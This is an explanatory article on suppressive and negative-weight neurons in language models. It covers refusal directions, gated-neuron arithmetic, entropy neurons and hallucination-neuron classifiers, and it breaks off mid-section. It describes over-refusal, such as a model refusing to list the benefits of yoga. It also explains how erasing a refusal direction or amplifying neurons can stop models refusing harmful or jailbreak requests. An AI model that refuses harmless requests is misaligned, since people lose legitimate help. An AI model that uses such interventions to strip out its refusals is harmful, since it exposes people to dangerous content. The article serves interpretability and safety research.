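# Suppressive and negative-weight neurons in language models, and what amplifying them does to safety

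## How a neuron can push against a behaviour

A suppressive neuron is a small unit in a language model whose output works against a word, a concept, or a behaviour such as refusing a dangerous request. Researchers can locate these neurons, switch them off or turn them up while the model runs, and measure whether the model refuses more often, accepts more false premises, or gives way more easily to a user who objects. The effect on safety should depend on what the neuron suppresses. Turning up a neuron that suppresses refusal should make the model more willing to help with harm, while turning up one that suppresses harmful compliance should have the opposite effect.

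The phrase "negative-weight neuron" can refer to a neuron of this kind, or to one that merely received a negative coefficient in a statistical classifier that predicts a behaviour from the activity of many neurons. The second sort need not push against anything, and telling the two apart requires understanding a little of the arithmetic inside the model.

### The residual stream and the gated neuron

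A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer takes it as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, write the update as

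x(next layer) = x + a + m

Here a is the output of the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is the output of the feed-forward layer (often called the MLP), which handles each token position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Since each part only adds to the stream, a researcher can examine the direction of one part's output on its own.

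Each feed-forward layer is made of neurons. QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open model, has 27,648 per layer, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). In older models such as GPT-2, a neuron has one vector of input weights. It takes the dot product of that vector with the residual stream, adds a constant, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by the result, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Newer models mostly use a gated design called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

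A gated neuron has two vectors of input weights, so it computes two dot products with the (normalised) residual stream: the gate value g and the up value u. Then

z = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

contribution to the residual stream = z × w

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so SiLU returns almost the gate value itself when that value is large and positive, and almost zero when it is very negative. In between, SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.28. The number z is the neuron's activation, which changes from token to token. The vector w holds the neuron's output weights, which stay fixed after training.

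### Three signs

Three numbers attached to a neuron can be negative, and only two of them bear on which way it pushes.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is the sign of its gate value times the sign of its up value (*The Signs Were Always There*, 2026). The activation can be strongly negative when the gate is open and the up value is negative. It is also negative, but usually small, when the gate value is slightly negative and the up value is positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) conclude in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron can add its output weights to the residual stream in one context and subtract them in another. For example, a neuron they examined in OLMo-7B promotes the word "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if its activation is positive.

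Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, give good evidence that the small dip below zero is more than noise. They picked out neurons whose input to the curved function has an unusual distribution, and set only the negative gate values of those neurons to zero. Doing this to 2% of the neurons doubled perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and doing it to 5% doubled perplexity in Qwen3 8B. Altering 1% was enough to greatly reduce grammatical accuracy, and the same treatment of randomly chosen neurons did far less damage. This result is about grammar and is not direct evidence about refusal, but it means that an analysis of only large positive activations can miss activity that the model relies on.

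**The sign of the output weights along a behaviour's direction.** To say that a neuron pushes against refusal, we first need a direction that represents refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a refusal direction. Erasing this direction from the residual stream stopped 13 open models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) instead subtracts the average over answered cases from the average over refused cases. This fits the term "refusal direction" better, because harmful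 and harmless prompts differ in topic as well as in how the model responds.

The sign of the refusal direction is a convention, since subtracting in the opposite order would flip it. Positive usually means towards refusal, as *EmoRSS* (2026) states explicitly. The dot product of the output weights w with the unit-length refusal direction then gives their component along it. If that component is negative, a positive activation pushes against refusal.

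Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, show why this sign matters. They took the average vocabulary vector for tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and subtracted the average for tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then scored each neuron by multiplying its component along the resulting direction by the change in its activation when they garbled a keyword in the prompt. When they instead ranked neurons only by the size of the activation change, switching off 50 neurons had less effect than switching off 10, because the longer list included neurons that pushed in opposite directions and partly cancelled each other out.

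Some measurements are designed to ignore the sign. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* examines neurons linked to a model's remarks that it is being tested, and compares their output weights with refusal directions by absolute cosine similarity. Strong alignment is 4.1 to 6.5 times as common among these neurons as among random ones from the same layers. These neurons are therefore related to refusal, but the statistic doesn't show whether they help or hinder it.

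Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both a neuron's up weights and its output weights doesn't change the model, because the activation z becomes −z and the output weights w become −w, leaving their product the same. A neuron with "negative output weights" in one copy of a model could therefore have positive ones in an equivalent copy. Only the neuron's contribution, its activation times its output weights, has a meaningful direction, so the contribution determines whether the neuron is suppressive.

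**The sign of a classifier coefficient.** Suppose a researcher records the activity of many neurons over thousands of answers, labels each answer as true or invented, and fits a classifier that gives every neuron a coefficient. A negative coefficient means only that, with the other neurons held equal, more activity in this one lowers the predicted chance of an invented answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use such a classifier to identify *H-Neurons*, which are hallucination-associated neurons with positive coefficients. They measure activity by CETT, which is the length of one neuron's output vector divided by the length of its layer's whole output. Because lengths have no sign, activations of 2 and −2 give the same CETT if the layer's total output has the same length, even though they push in opposite directions. A coefficient fitted to CETT therefore can't show on its own which way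 the neuron pushes.

### A worked example

For example, a neuron's output weights might have a component of −0.5 along the refusal direction. If the gate value on one token is 2 and the up value is about 1.14, the activation is about 2. The neuron then contributes about 2 × −0.5 = −1.0 along that direction, which pushes against refusal. Tripling the activation changes the contribution to about −3.0.

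On another token, the gate value is −1 and the up value is about 0.74, so the activation is about −0.2. The contribution is −0.2 × −0.5 = +0.1, a slight push *towards* refusal. Tripling that gives +0.3.

The same amplification has weakened refusal on the first token and strengthened it on the second. In general, multiplying the activation by a factor k changes the contribution along the refusal direction by

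(k − 1) × z × (component of w along the direction)

With a positive k the contribution never changes sign. Amplification enlarges whatever the neuron was already doing on that token.

A neuron's total contribution over a prompt can be misleading. If the neuron has activation 2 on one token and −0.2 on the other 29, its contributions add up to +1.9, in favour of refusal, although its one strong response is against refusal. Which tokens count has to be tested, and some evidence suggests that the start of the answer counts most. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of refusal openers and compliant openers at the first generated token, and the higher-scoring set matched the model's actual behaviour on 94–100% of harmful prompts across three model families. A neuron that pushes hard against refusal halfway through the answer may therefore have very little effect on whether the model refuses.

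The formula also covers only the direct push. Later layers take the altered stream as input and may amplify the change or undo it.

### Amplifying, ablating and reversing

Amplifying a neuron means multiplying its activation by a factor above 1 while the model runs. Gao and colleagues use factors from 0 to 3, where 0 switches the neuron off, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 3 triples its activation. Ablating a neuron means removing its contribution, most simply by setting its activation to zero. Liu and colleagues set the neuron's output weights to zero instead, which has the same effect. A gentler version replaces the activation with its average over many prompts, which keeps the constant part of the neuron's push and removes only the part that varies from prompt to prompt.

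The terms *suppressing* and *suppressive* are easy to confuse. Gao and colleagues use *suppressing* a neuron to mean turning it down by applying a factor below 1. A *suppressive* neuron is one whose contribution pushes against something else. Suppressing a neuron that is suppressive towards refusal should therefore increase refusal.

Reversing a neuron also differs from ablating it, because a reversed neuron does more than stop promoting a behaviour. It pushes against the behaviour and can offset neighbours that still promote it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compares the two operations on a problem unrelated to safety, models that get stuck repeating themselves. In one small model, setting the three neurons that most promoted looping to zero cut failures from 13 in 128 runs to 4. Multiplying just one of them by −1 cut failures to none but somewhat reduced benchmark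 performance.

### What this predicts for safety

Any prediction about safety needs a measure of it. The compliance rate is the share of prompts on which a model goes along with something it should resist. Gao and colleagues compute it on four sets of prompts:

- questions with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers, where the model fails if it answers without correcting the premise;
- questions that come with fabricated context, where it fails if it adopts the fabrication;
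- questions it first answers correctly, where it fails if it switches to a wrong answer after the user objects;
- harmful requests inside a jailbreak template (wording meant to get past a model's safety training), where it fails if it gives harmful content.

A lower rate is better on all four, though a model that has stopped producing sensible text could also score low on the last.

Over-refusal is the opposite failure, refusing harmless requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, report it as the share of benign prompts refused, alongside the refusal rate on harmful ones. They computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so a neuron that looks suppressive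 along one may be close to neutral along another. Yet adding any of the directions to the residual stream raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. Both rates are therefore necessary, because an intervention that "improves refusal" may only have made the model refuse everything.

The table below sets out the expectations based on those measures. "Safe behaviour" means actions such as refusing a harmful request or correcting a false premise, and "unsafe behaviour" means complying with the request or playing along with the premise.

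| | Neuron amplified | Neuron ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **Neuron opposes safe behaviour** | Safety should fall | Safety should rise |
| **Neuron opposes unsafe behaviour** | Safety should rise | Safety should fall |

The table's predictions still need testing. They assume that the neuron pushes the same way on the tokens that matter, which the worked example shows it may not, and that the rest of the network does not change. Siu and colleagues warn that removing one component can lead others to compensate, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the neuron had no effect. They also find that some whole feed-forward layers write against the refusal direction, even in models that refuse. Opposition to refusal is apparently a normal part of how these models compute their answers, and a single neuron that opposes it may make only a small contribution to a sum that still favours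 refusal.

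## What the output weights show

A neuron's output weights stay fixed after training, so a researcher can learn something about what the neuron does without running the model. At the end of its computation, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the token's unembedding vector with the final, normalised residual stream. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A neuron adds a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream, so the similarity between those weights and a token's unembedding vector shows whether a positive activation directly raises or lowers that token's score.

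### Reading a neuron against the vocabulary

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, which is too many similarities to read one by one for every neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look at the shape of the whole distribution. Write s for the cosine similarity between the output weights and one token's unembedding vector, μ for the average of s over the vocabulary, and σ for its standard deviation. Then

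skew = average of ((s − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((s − μ) / σ)⁴

A cube keeps its sign, so skew is negative when the extreme values lie mostly below the average and positive when they lie mostly above it. A fourth power is never negative and grows very quickly, so kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from all the others. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. (Some papers subtract the 3 and report "excess kurtosis".)

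For example, a vocabulary might have ten tokens, one of which is an opening parenthesis. Neuron A has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with the parenthesis and 0 with every other token. The average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the parenthesis is 3 standard deviations below the average and the other nine tokens are a third of a standard deviation above it. The skew is (9 × 1/27 − 27) / 10, or about −2.7, and the kurtosis is (9 × 1/81 + 81) / 10, or about 8.1. The table compares this neuron with two others.

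| Invented neuron | Similarity with "(" | Similarity with the other nine | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0 | −2.7 | 8.1 | Suppression |
| B | +0.5 | 0 | +2.7 | 8.1 | Prediction |
| C | +0.3 | +0.3 for four, −0.3 for five | 0 | 1 | Partition |

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron with high kurtosis and positive skew a prediction neuron, and one with high kurtosis and negative skew a suppression neuron. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary into two groups, which gives it a high variance. They found clear examples of all three in GPT-2 medium. One neuron raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A third raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't.

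They also noticed that, oddly, a suppression neuron that lowers the scores of years activates far more often when the next token is a year. Their explanation is that suppression neurons respond when a token is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens together produce a better-calibrated guess. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) report a consistent result in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". The best classifiers based on a single neuron used suppression neurons and did about as well as the language model.

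This matters for safety research because a neuron can be active during the behavior it suppresses. A neuron that opposes refusal might well be most active when the model is about to refuse, so anyone who looked only at its activity would think it promotes refusal.

### Where suppression happens in older models

The first evidence that neurons remove information on a large scale came from OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons that respond to only a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to activate at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 token detectors.

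Over 80% of these neurons suppress the token that triggers them. One neuron in layer 10 responds to "school" and its variants, and its output weights promote "girl", "boy" and "district" but suppress "school" itself. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing the current word from the residual stream, which starts out representing that word and has to end up representing the next one. The sign of the effect is easy to read in OPT because its neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Their activations are never negative, so output weights that point away from "school" can never promote it.

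Token detectors are in the first half of the network and oppose the word the model has just processed. The suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe are near the end of the network and oppose words the model might produce next. In five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons become more common after the halfway point, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, show much the same pattern.

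Lad and colleagues extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons peak at about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of every model. In Phi models, suppression neurons make up as much as a quarter of a layer, several times the share in GPT-2 or Pythia. Lad and colleagues suggest that the last layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed. In some Pythia models, however, the prediction becomes *less* certain in the final layers, so some of this suppression may reduce overconfidence. The evidence is a correlation between neuron counts and depth. Lad and colleagues removed whole layers, which doesn't isolate what the suppression neurons contribute.

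### What changes in gated models

Classifying neurons by skew is less reliable in newer models because a gated neuron's activation can take either sign, so one with negative skew may promote its tokens instead of suppressing them. Gerstner and Schütze adapted the method to OLMo-7B by multiplying the skew by the cosine similarity of the neuron's gate weights and up weights. If these weights point in similar directions, an input that opens the gate will tend to produce a positive up value as well, so the activation will usually be positive. It will usually be negative if they point in opposite directions. The product therefore gives a guess at the neuron's usual effect.

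The rule gives only a guess, which Gerstner and Schütze themselves say isn't very trustworthy. In the models they studied, the two input vectors are mostly close to perpendicular, so they provide little evidence for the rule to use. Of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, the rule labels 1,319 as prediction neurons and 410 as suppression neurons. Both kinds occur mostly in the final layers, as in GPT-2. I trust their location more than the ratio between them.

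The split between the two depends on the guess, while the location does not.

Another of their measures avoids the problem with skew. It is the similarity between a neuron's up weights and its output weights, which stays the same if the signs of both vectors are flipped. They call a neuron a depletion neuron if the two vectors point in opposite directions, since it then tends to remove from the stream whatever it detects. In all 12 gated models they examined, the typical similarity is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. In GPT-2, comparable neurons are mostly in the early layers, so the older view that early layers erase the current word may not apply to gated models.

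Some recent models run the same block of layers several times before answering. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) find that each pass through the block often repeats the stages that an ordinary model goes through once. A suppression neuron inside the repeated block acts on the same token position several times, so its output weights don't show how much it adds in total.

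### Entropy neurons

A neuron can also change a model's output without favouring or opposing any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its direct effect varied less across the logits than any other neuron's. This was puzzling because a neuron in the last layer has no later layers to influence.

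The explanation is the normalisation step just before the model computes its logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread. The neuron's output weights are large but almost perpendicular to the unembedding vectors. When it activates, it makes the stream bigger in a direction that has almost no direct effect on any logit, and the division then shrinks the rest of the stream. All the logits move closer together, their order stays mostly the same, and the model becomes less confident. The name comes from entropy, the standard measure of this uncertainty.

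For example, suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request, and its logits are 4 for "Sorry", 2 for "Sure" and 0 for a third token. The probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron halves the logits, the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. A model that always picks the most likely token would still open with "Sorry", but one that samples would open with "Sure" about twice as often, even though the neuron has nothing to do with refusal. A drop in refusals after amplification therefore doesn't by itself show that a neuron opposes refusal.

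Gurnee and colleagues tested their explanation by fixing the neuron's activation at increasingly high values and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The divisor rose dramatically and the predictions became less certain, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. In some cases, though, a higher activation reduced uncertainty. They also found a neuron in the previous layer that had nearly opposite output weights and made the model more confident. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found only two entropy neurons, both in the last layer.

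### From words to refusal

The same approach works for refusal, which isn't a token, if we replace the unembedding vector with a refusal direction. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) do this for six chat models in *From Detection to Refusal*. They start with 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a word, such as a request to make a "bomb" and a request to make a "model" out of everyday items. The model typically refuses the first and answers the second. At each layer, they average the residual stream over each whole response, then subtract the average for the harmless prompts from that for the harmful ones.

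They then take each neuron's average contribution over its responses to the harmful prompts and project it onto that layer's direction. Because the output weights are fixed, the score simplifies to

score = (average activation) × (dot product of w with the refusal direction)

This improves on looking at weights alone because it includes the activation's actual sign, so a neuron whose weights point against refusal can still get a positive score.

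Chu and colleagues label the neurons with large positive scores "safety neurons" and scale up the top 1% to make models refuse more harmful requests. Their selection rule leaves out neurons with large negative scores, and their main experiments don't single these out for amplification or removal, even though these neurons are the natural candidates for suppressing refusal. It would be easy to run the same experiments on the neurons with the most negative scores.

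Such a ranking can mislead. The score uses only responses to harmful prompts, so it can't distinguish a neuron that pushes against refusal by the same amount in every conversation from one that does so only when the model is deciding whether to refuse. Averaging can also hide a strong push on the one token that matters. Because the direction comes from whole responses, it probably captures other differences between a short refusal and a set of instructions, such as length and formatting.

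The positive end of the ranking is fairly reliable. When Chu and colleagues recomputed it on random subsets containing 80% of the prompt pairs, the sets of safety neurons overlapped by 72–91%, depending on the model (the number of neurons two sets share, divided by the number of distinct neurons across both). Setting the top-ranked neurons to zero also sharply reduced how much certain later attention heads wrote along the refusal direction, while zeroing the same number of random neurons had little effect. This is good evidence that the selected neurons feed into later refusal signals, but it doesn't show whether neurons at the negative end have the opposite effect.

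### A case where the projection and a causal test agree

Negative projections and causal tests agree most clearly for attention heads, not neurons. A head is one unit of a layer's attention part. Like neurons, heads add vectors to the residual stream, so researchers can project their outputs in the same way.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. In three fully trained Pythia models, they replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts and selected the head whose replacement reduced this difference the most. They reported which way its output pointed only after selecting it.

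| Model | Projection on the repeated name | Fall in logit difference after replacement | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −6.22 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | −2.10 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | −7.27 | 1.59 | 99% |

All three heads write against the repeated name, and removing their output makes the model favour that name more. The projection played no part in choosing the heads, so its sign is independent evidence that they suppress the name. However, its size is a poor guide to how much removing the output matters. The 1B model has the strongest projection but the smallest effect, and it still chooses the correct name 99% of the time without the head's usual output.

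The way these heads change during training supports the same reading. Early on, the models prefer the repeated name, and the head in the 160M model has a projection of only −0.034. A thousand training steps later, as the model starts to recover, the projection has reached −1.338. Dahiya and Blondin also copied the fully trained head's parameters into the early model, which closed 35% of the gap in logit difference between the early and final models at 160M, 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B. The head's learned parameters therefore account for much of the recovery, although other parts of the model clearly contribute.

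These projections measure what the heads write on real prompts, so they include the information that a neuron's output weights lack. The task is also much simpler than refusal, because the heads suppress a single name.

### What the weights leave open

The most basic thing the output weights leave out is the sign of the activation. One depletion neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined in OLMo-7B has output weights that point away from "again", and when its activation is positive it pushes the model towards words like "meanwhile" or "instead". But on the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, a slightly negative gate value makes the activation negative, and the neuron promotes "again", the opposite of what one would expect judging by its output weights alone.

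Such slightly negative gate values, a kind of negative pre-activation, are important in some neurons. Kong and colleagues found that removing them from a small group of neurons damages grammar. As a stricter control, they removed the negative values from a much larger group of other neurons, enough to make the model equally bad at predicting text overall. Grammar stayed largely intact, and the model did worse on other kinds of benchmark than it had after the first intervention. The damage to grammar therefore isn't just a side effect of a generally weaker model.

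Output weights also show little about effects that pass through later layers. Attention heads are often effectively switched off because they put all their attention on the first token, which contributes very little to their output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that control this. When they deleted one neuron's contribution from the input to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. A neuron like this could weaken refusal by switching off a head that supports it, even if the neuron's output weights have no noticeable component along the refusal direction.

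For neurons in early layers, comparing the output weights with the vectors the model uses to represent incoming tokens may be more informative than comparing them with the unembedding vectors it uses to score the next token. Gerstner and Schütze used the incoming-token vectors to find "Philippines" and "Manila" in the output weights of a layer 4 neuron in OLMo-7B that activates on "Philippines".

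Suppressing the word "Sorry" may not suppress refusal. Liu and colleagues showed that the relative scores of refusal openers and compliant openers closely track what an unmodified model goes on to do, but an intervention could break that link. If a neuron lowers the score of "Sorry", the model might start with "I can't" and refuse anyway, or open with "Sure" and then decline in the second sentence. To test this, a researcher would have to amplify a neuron that lowers the score of "Sorry", judge the complete answers, and compare them with the answers produced by amplifying neurons that lower the scores of equally common words unrelated to refusal.

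## What classifiers trained on neuron activity show

Studying output weights means starting from a neuron and working out what it promotes or suppresses. Many researchers instead start from a behaviour and fit a classifier to find the neurons whose activity predicts it. Neurons with negative coefficients in this classifier are the second kind of "negative-weight neuron".

Other researchers have since repeated the neuron selection from the H-Neurons work with different models and stricter checks. The classifiers predict invented answers fairly well, but it is much less clear that the selected neurons are special, and a negative coefficient is very weak evidence about what a neuron does.

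### Selecting the neurons

Gao and colleagues start with TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness so that its answers can vary. They keep only the questions it gets right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and the wrong responses must be actual answers, not refusals such as "I don't know". This leaves 1,000 always-right and 1,000 always-wrong questions for training. The filter removes lucky guesses and one-off slips, but also doubtful cases, so the two groups are probably easier to tell apart than right and wrong answers in ordinary use.

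OpenAI's GPT-4o then marks the tokens that contain the factual claim. If the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", GPT-4o marks "Sydney".

The next step is to compute CETT for every neuron. With z for a neuron's activation, w for its output weights and m for the whole output of its layer, the value at one token is

CETT = ‖z × w‖ / ‖m‖ = (|z| × ‖w‖) / ‖m‖

Double bars mean the length of a vector, and single bars mean the absolute value of a number. For example, a neuron with activation 2 and output weights of length 0.5, in a layer whose output has length 10, has a CETT of 0.1. The values in a layer needn't add up to 1, because the neurons' outputs partly cancel each other.

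Every neuron gets two scores for each response, its average CETT over the answer tokens and its average over all the other tokens. The 2,000 responses therefore produce 4,000 training examples in four equal groups: invented answers, true answers, the words around invented answers, and the words around true answers. Only the invented answers are the positive class. Gao and colleagues chose this setup to avoid picking neurons that respond to any factual answer, or to fluent text in general.

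Finally, they fit a logistic regression. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the CETT scores, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the coefficients, the predicted chance of an invented answer is

sigmoid(θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + …)

and the fitting procedure looks for the coefficients that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

The second term, the L1 penalty, increases the loss in proportion to the absolute value of each coefficient, so a neuron that improves the prediction only slightly gets a coefficient of exactly zero. Usually fewer than 0.1% of neurons get a positive coefficient, and these are the H-Neurons.

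The number λ controls how many neurons the classifier keeps. Gao and colleagues try several values and choose the one that maximises the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out cases and the model's performance on TriviaQA when they turn the selected neurons down. This is a sensible compromise, but it favours neurons the model can do without on TriviaQA, so if turning down H-Neurons leaves TriviaQA performance intact, that isn't an independent finding about them.

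### How well the classifier predicts

Gao and colleagues test the classifier on one sampled answer per question, which is closer to normal use. They add NQ-Open, which contains questions people asked on the web, and BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions, and compare the H-Neuron classifier with one that uses random neurons. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) put the original accuracy advantage at about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open, for one family of models.

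The H-Neuron classifier for Llama-3.1-8B failed on fabricated questions, which ask about things that don't exist. It was right 43.1% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 50.6% for a classifier using random neurons. One bad result among many good ones doesn't overturn the general finding, but fabricated questions are a case where a hallucination detector would be especially useful. Being wrong about a real person and inventing facts about an imaginary one may involve different activity inside the model.

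The main result has held up in replications. Hugo Nguyen repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, as a personal project without peer review. In *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* (2026), he reports 76.5% accuracy on 780 test cases that share no questions with the training data, compared with 77.7% on a test set that shares some. Memorised questions therefore explain very little of the performance.

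Nguyen's classifier also had an AUROC of 0.843. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen invented answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cavus and colleagues tested the same model and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it:

| Test set | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 | 0.612 |

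They conclude that their classifiers beat their baseline by more than the original ones did on TriviaQA and BioASQ. This compares AUROC with accuracy, which are on different scales, so it's safer to conclude only that the classifiers work. They also count refusals as wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues leave them out. A question that the model always declines could therefore end up in the hallucinated group, and the classifier might partly be separating answers from refusals. This is a minor problem for a study of hallucination, but it would be a serious one for anyone hoping to use the selected neurons to study refusal.

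### What a negative coefficient means

The sign of a coefficient depends on which class is positive, and the current version of the H-Neurons paper is inconsistent about this. The text treats invented answers as the positive class, but the printed equation labels true answers 1 and invented ones 0. The equation is very likely a misprint, because the documentation for Gao and colleagues' released code matches the text, describing a contrast between invented answer tokens and everything else. If the equation were correct, the H-Neurons would be more active on true answers.

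The paper also defines H-Neurons first as all neurons with non-zero coefficients and later as only those with positive coefficients. The code documentation settles this too, because the instructions are to scale the neurons with positive weights. Neurons with negative coefficients are therefore not H-Neurons, and the experiments that scale H-Neurons provide no evidence about what amplifying those neurons would do.

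When invented answers are the positive class, a negative coefficient means that a neuron's share of its layer's output tends to be larger on tokens that aren't part of an invented answer, holding the other neurons equal. This doesn't show that the neuron represents truth or works against hallucination, because there are more mundane explanations.

Two thirds of the negative examples in the training data are averages over the words around an answer, not over true answers. A neuron that is active on "The capital of" and inactive on names would help the classifier rule these examples out, so it could get a negative coefficient without having any connection to truth.

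A neuron can also get a negative coefficient because it corrects for another neuron. For example, suppose neuron A's CETT rises by 0.1 when an answer is invented, and by another 0.1 when the answer is a person's name. Neuron B's CETT rises by 0.1 only for names. Subtracting B's CETT from A's leaves only the rise for invented answers, so the classifier might give A a coefficient of 10 and B a coefficient of −10, even though B is equally active on true and invented answers.

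A neuron's CETT can also fall without any change in the neuron, because the denominator is the length of its layer's whole output. If the neuron's contribution has length 1 on both true and invented answers, but the layer's output has length 10 on true answers and 20 on invented ones, its CETT falls from 0.1 to 0.05. This could affect the sign of one neuron's coefficient, but it may not matter much for prediction. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical question answering, replaced CETT with a simpler measure that has no denominator, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.003 in almost every case.

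### Opposite neurons with the same coefficient

Even if a neuron's CETT does change with the truth of the answer, the neuron might push the model either towards a false answer or away from one. Suppose two neurons in the same layer write in exactly opposite directions, one towards accepting a false premise and one against it. Their activations are always equal in size, and the layer's total output has length 10.

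| | CETT on true answers | CETT on invented answers | Push towards accepting the premise, on invented answers | The same push after tripling the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.1 | 0.2 | +2 | +6 |
| Neuron B | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2 | −6 |

The classifier receives identical numbers for A and B, so it can give both the same positive coefficient. If both were more active on true answers instead, it could give both the same negative coefficient. But tripling A alone would add 4 to the push towards accepting the premise, while tripling B alone would subtract 4. Tripling both would leave the push unchanged because the two effects cancel.

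Keeping the sign of the activation doesn't solve this. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) also calls its measure CETT, but defines it as the signed activation times the length of the output weights, without dividing by the layer's output. Neurons A and B could have different scores under this measure. However, the sign reversal that Gerstner and Schütze describe, which leaves a gated model unchanged, would flip the signs of both the activation and the fitted coefficient. Negative coefficients also mean different things in the two studies, so their lists aren't directly comparable.

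Both cases lack the direction of the output weights. To decide whether a negative-coefficient neuron is suppressive, a researcher still needs to measure its contribution along the behaviour's direction and run a causal test.

### Are these particular neurons special?

A small set of neurons can predict a behaviour well without being the only set that does. This is especially likely with the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the coefficients and so doesn't favour one neuron over another that carries the same information. Suppose two neurons always have identical CETT scores, and the best prediction needs their coefficients to add up to 4. The L1 penalty is the same whether the coefficients are 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2, so the classifier may use only one of the neurons. The L2 penalty, a common alternative, adds the squares of the coefficients, so it is lowest when both are 2.

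| Coefficients | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 |

The L2 penalty is smallest when the two neurons share the weight equally. The L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split between them, so with real neurons, which are similar but not identical, small chance differences in the data can determine which one gets the weight. The other may get a coefficient of zero and drop off the list.

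Cavus and colleagues checked whether this happens with Gemma 3 4B. For each selected neuron, they looked for an unselected neuron whose activity had a correlation with it above 0.7 or below -0.7. They also refitted the classifier on five bootstrap samples (random redraws of the training cases) and measured the overlap between the selections with Jaccard similarity, which Chu and colleagues also used for their safety neurons. Finally, they fitted an L2 classifier and checked how many of the neurons selected by the L1 classifier were among its top-ranked neurons.

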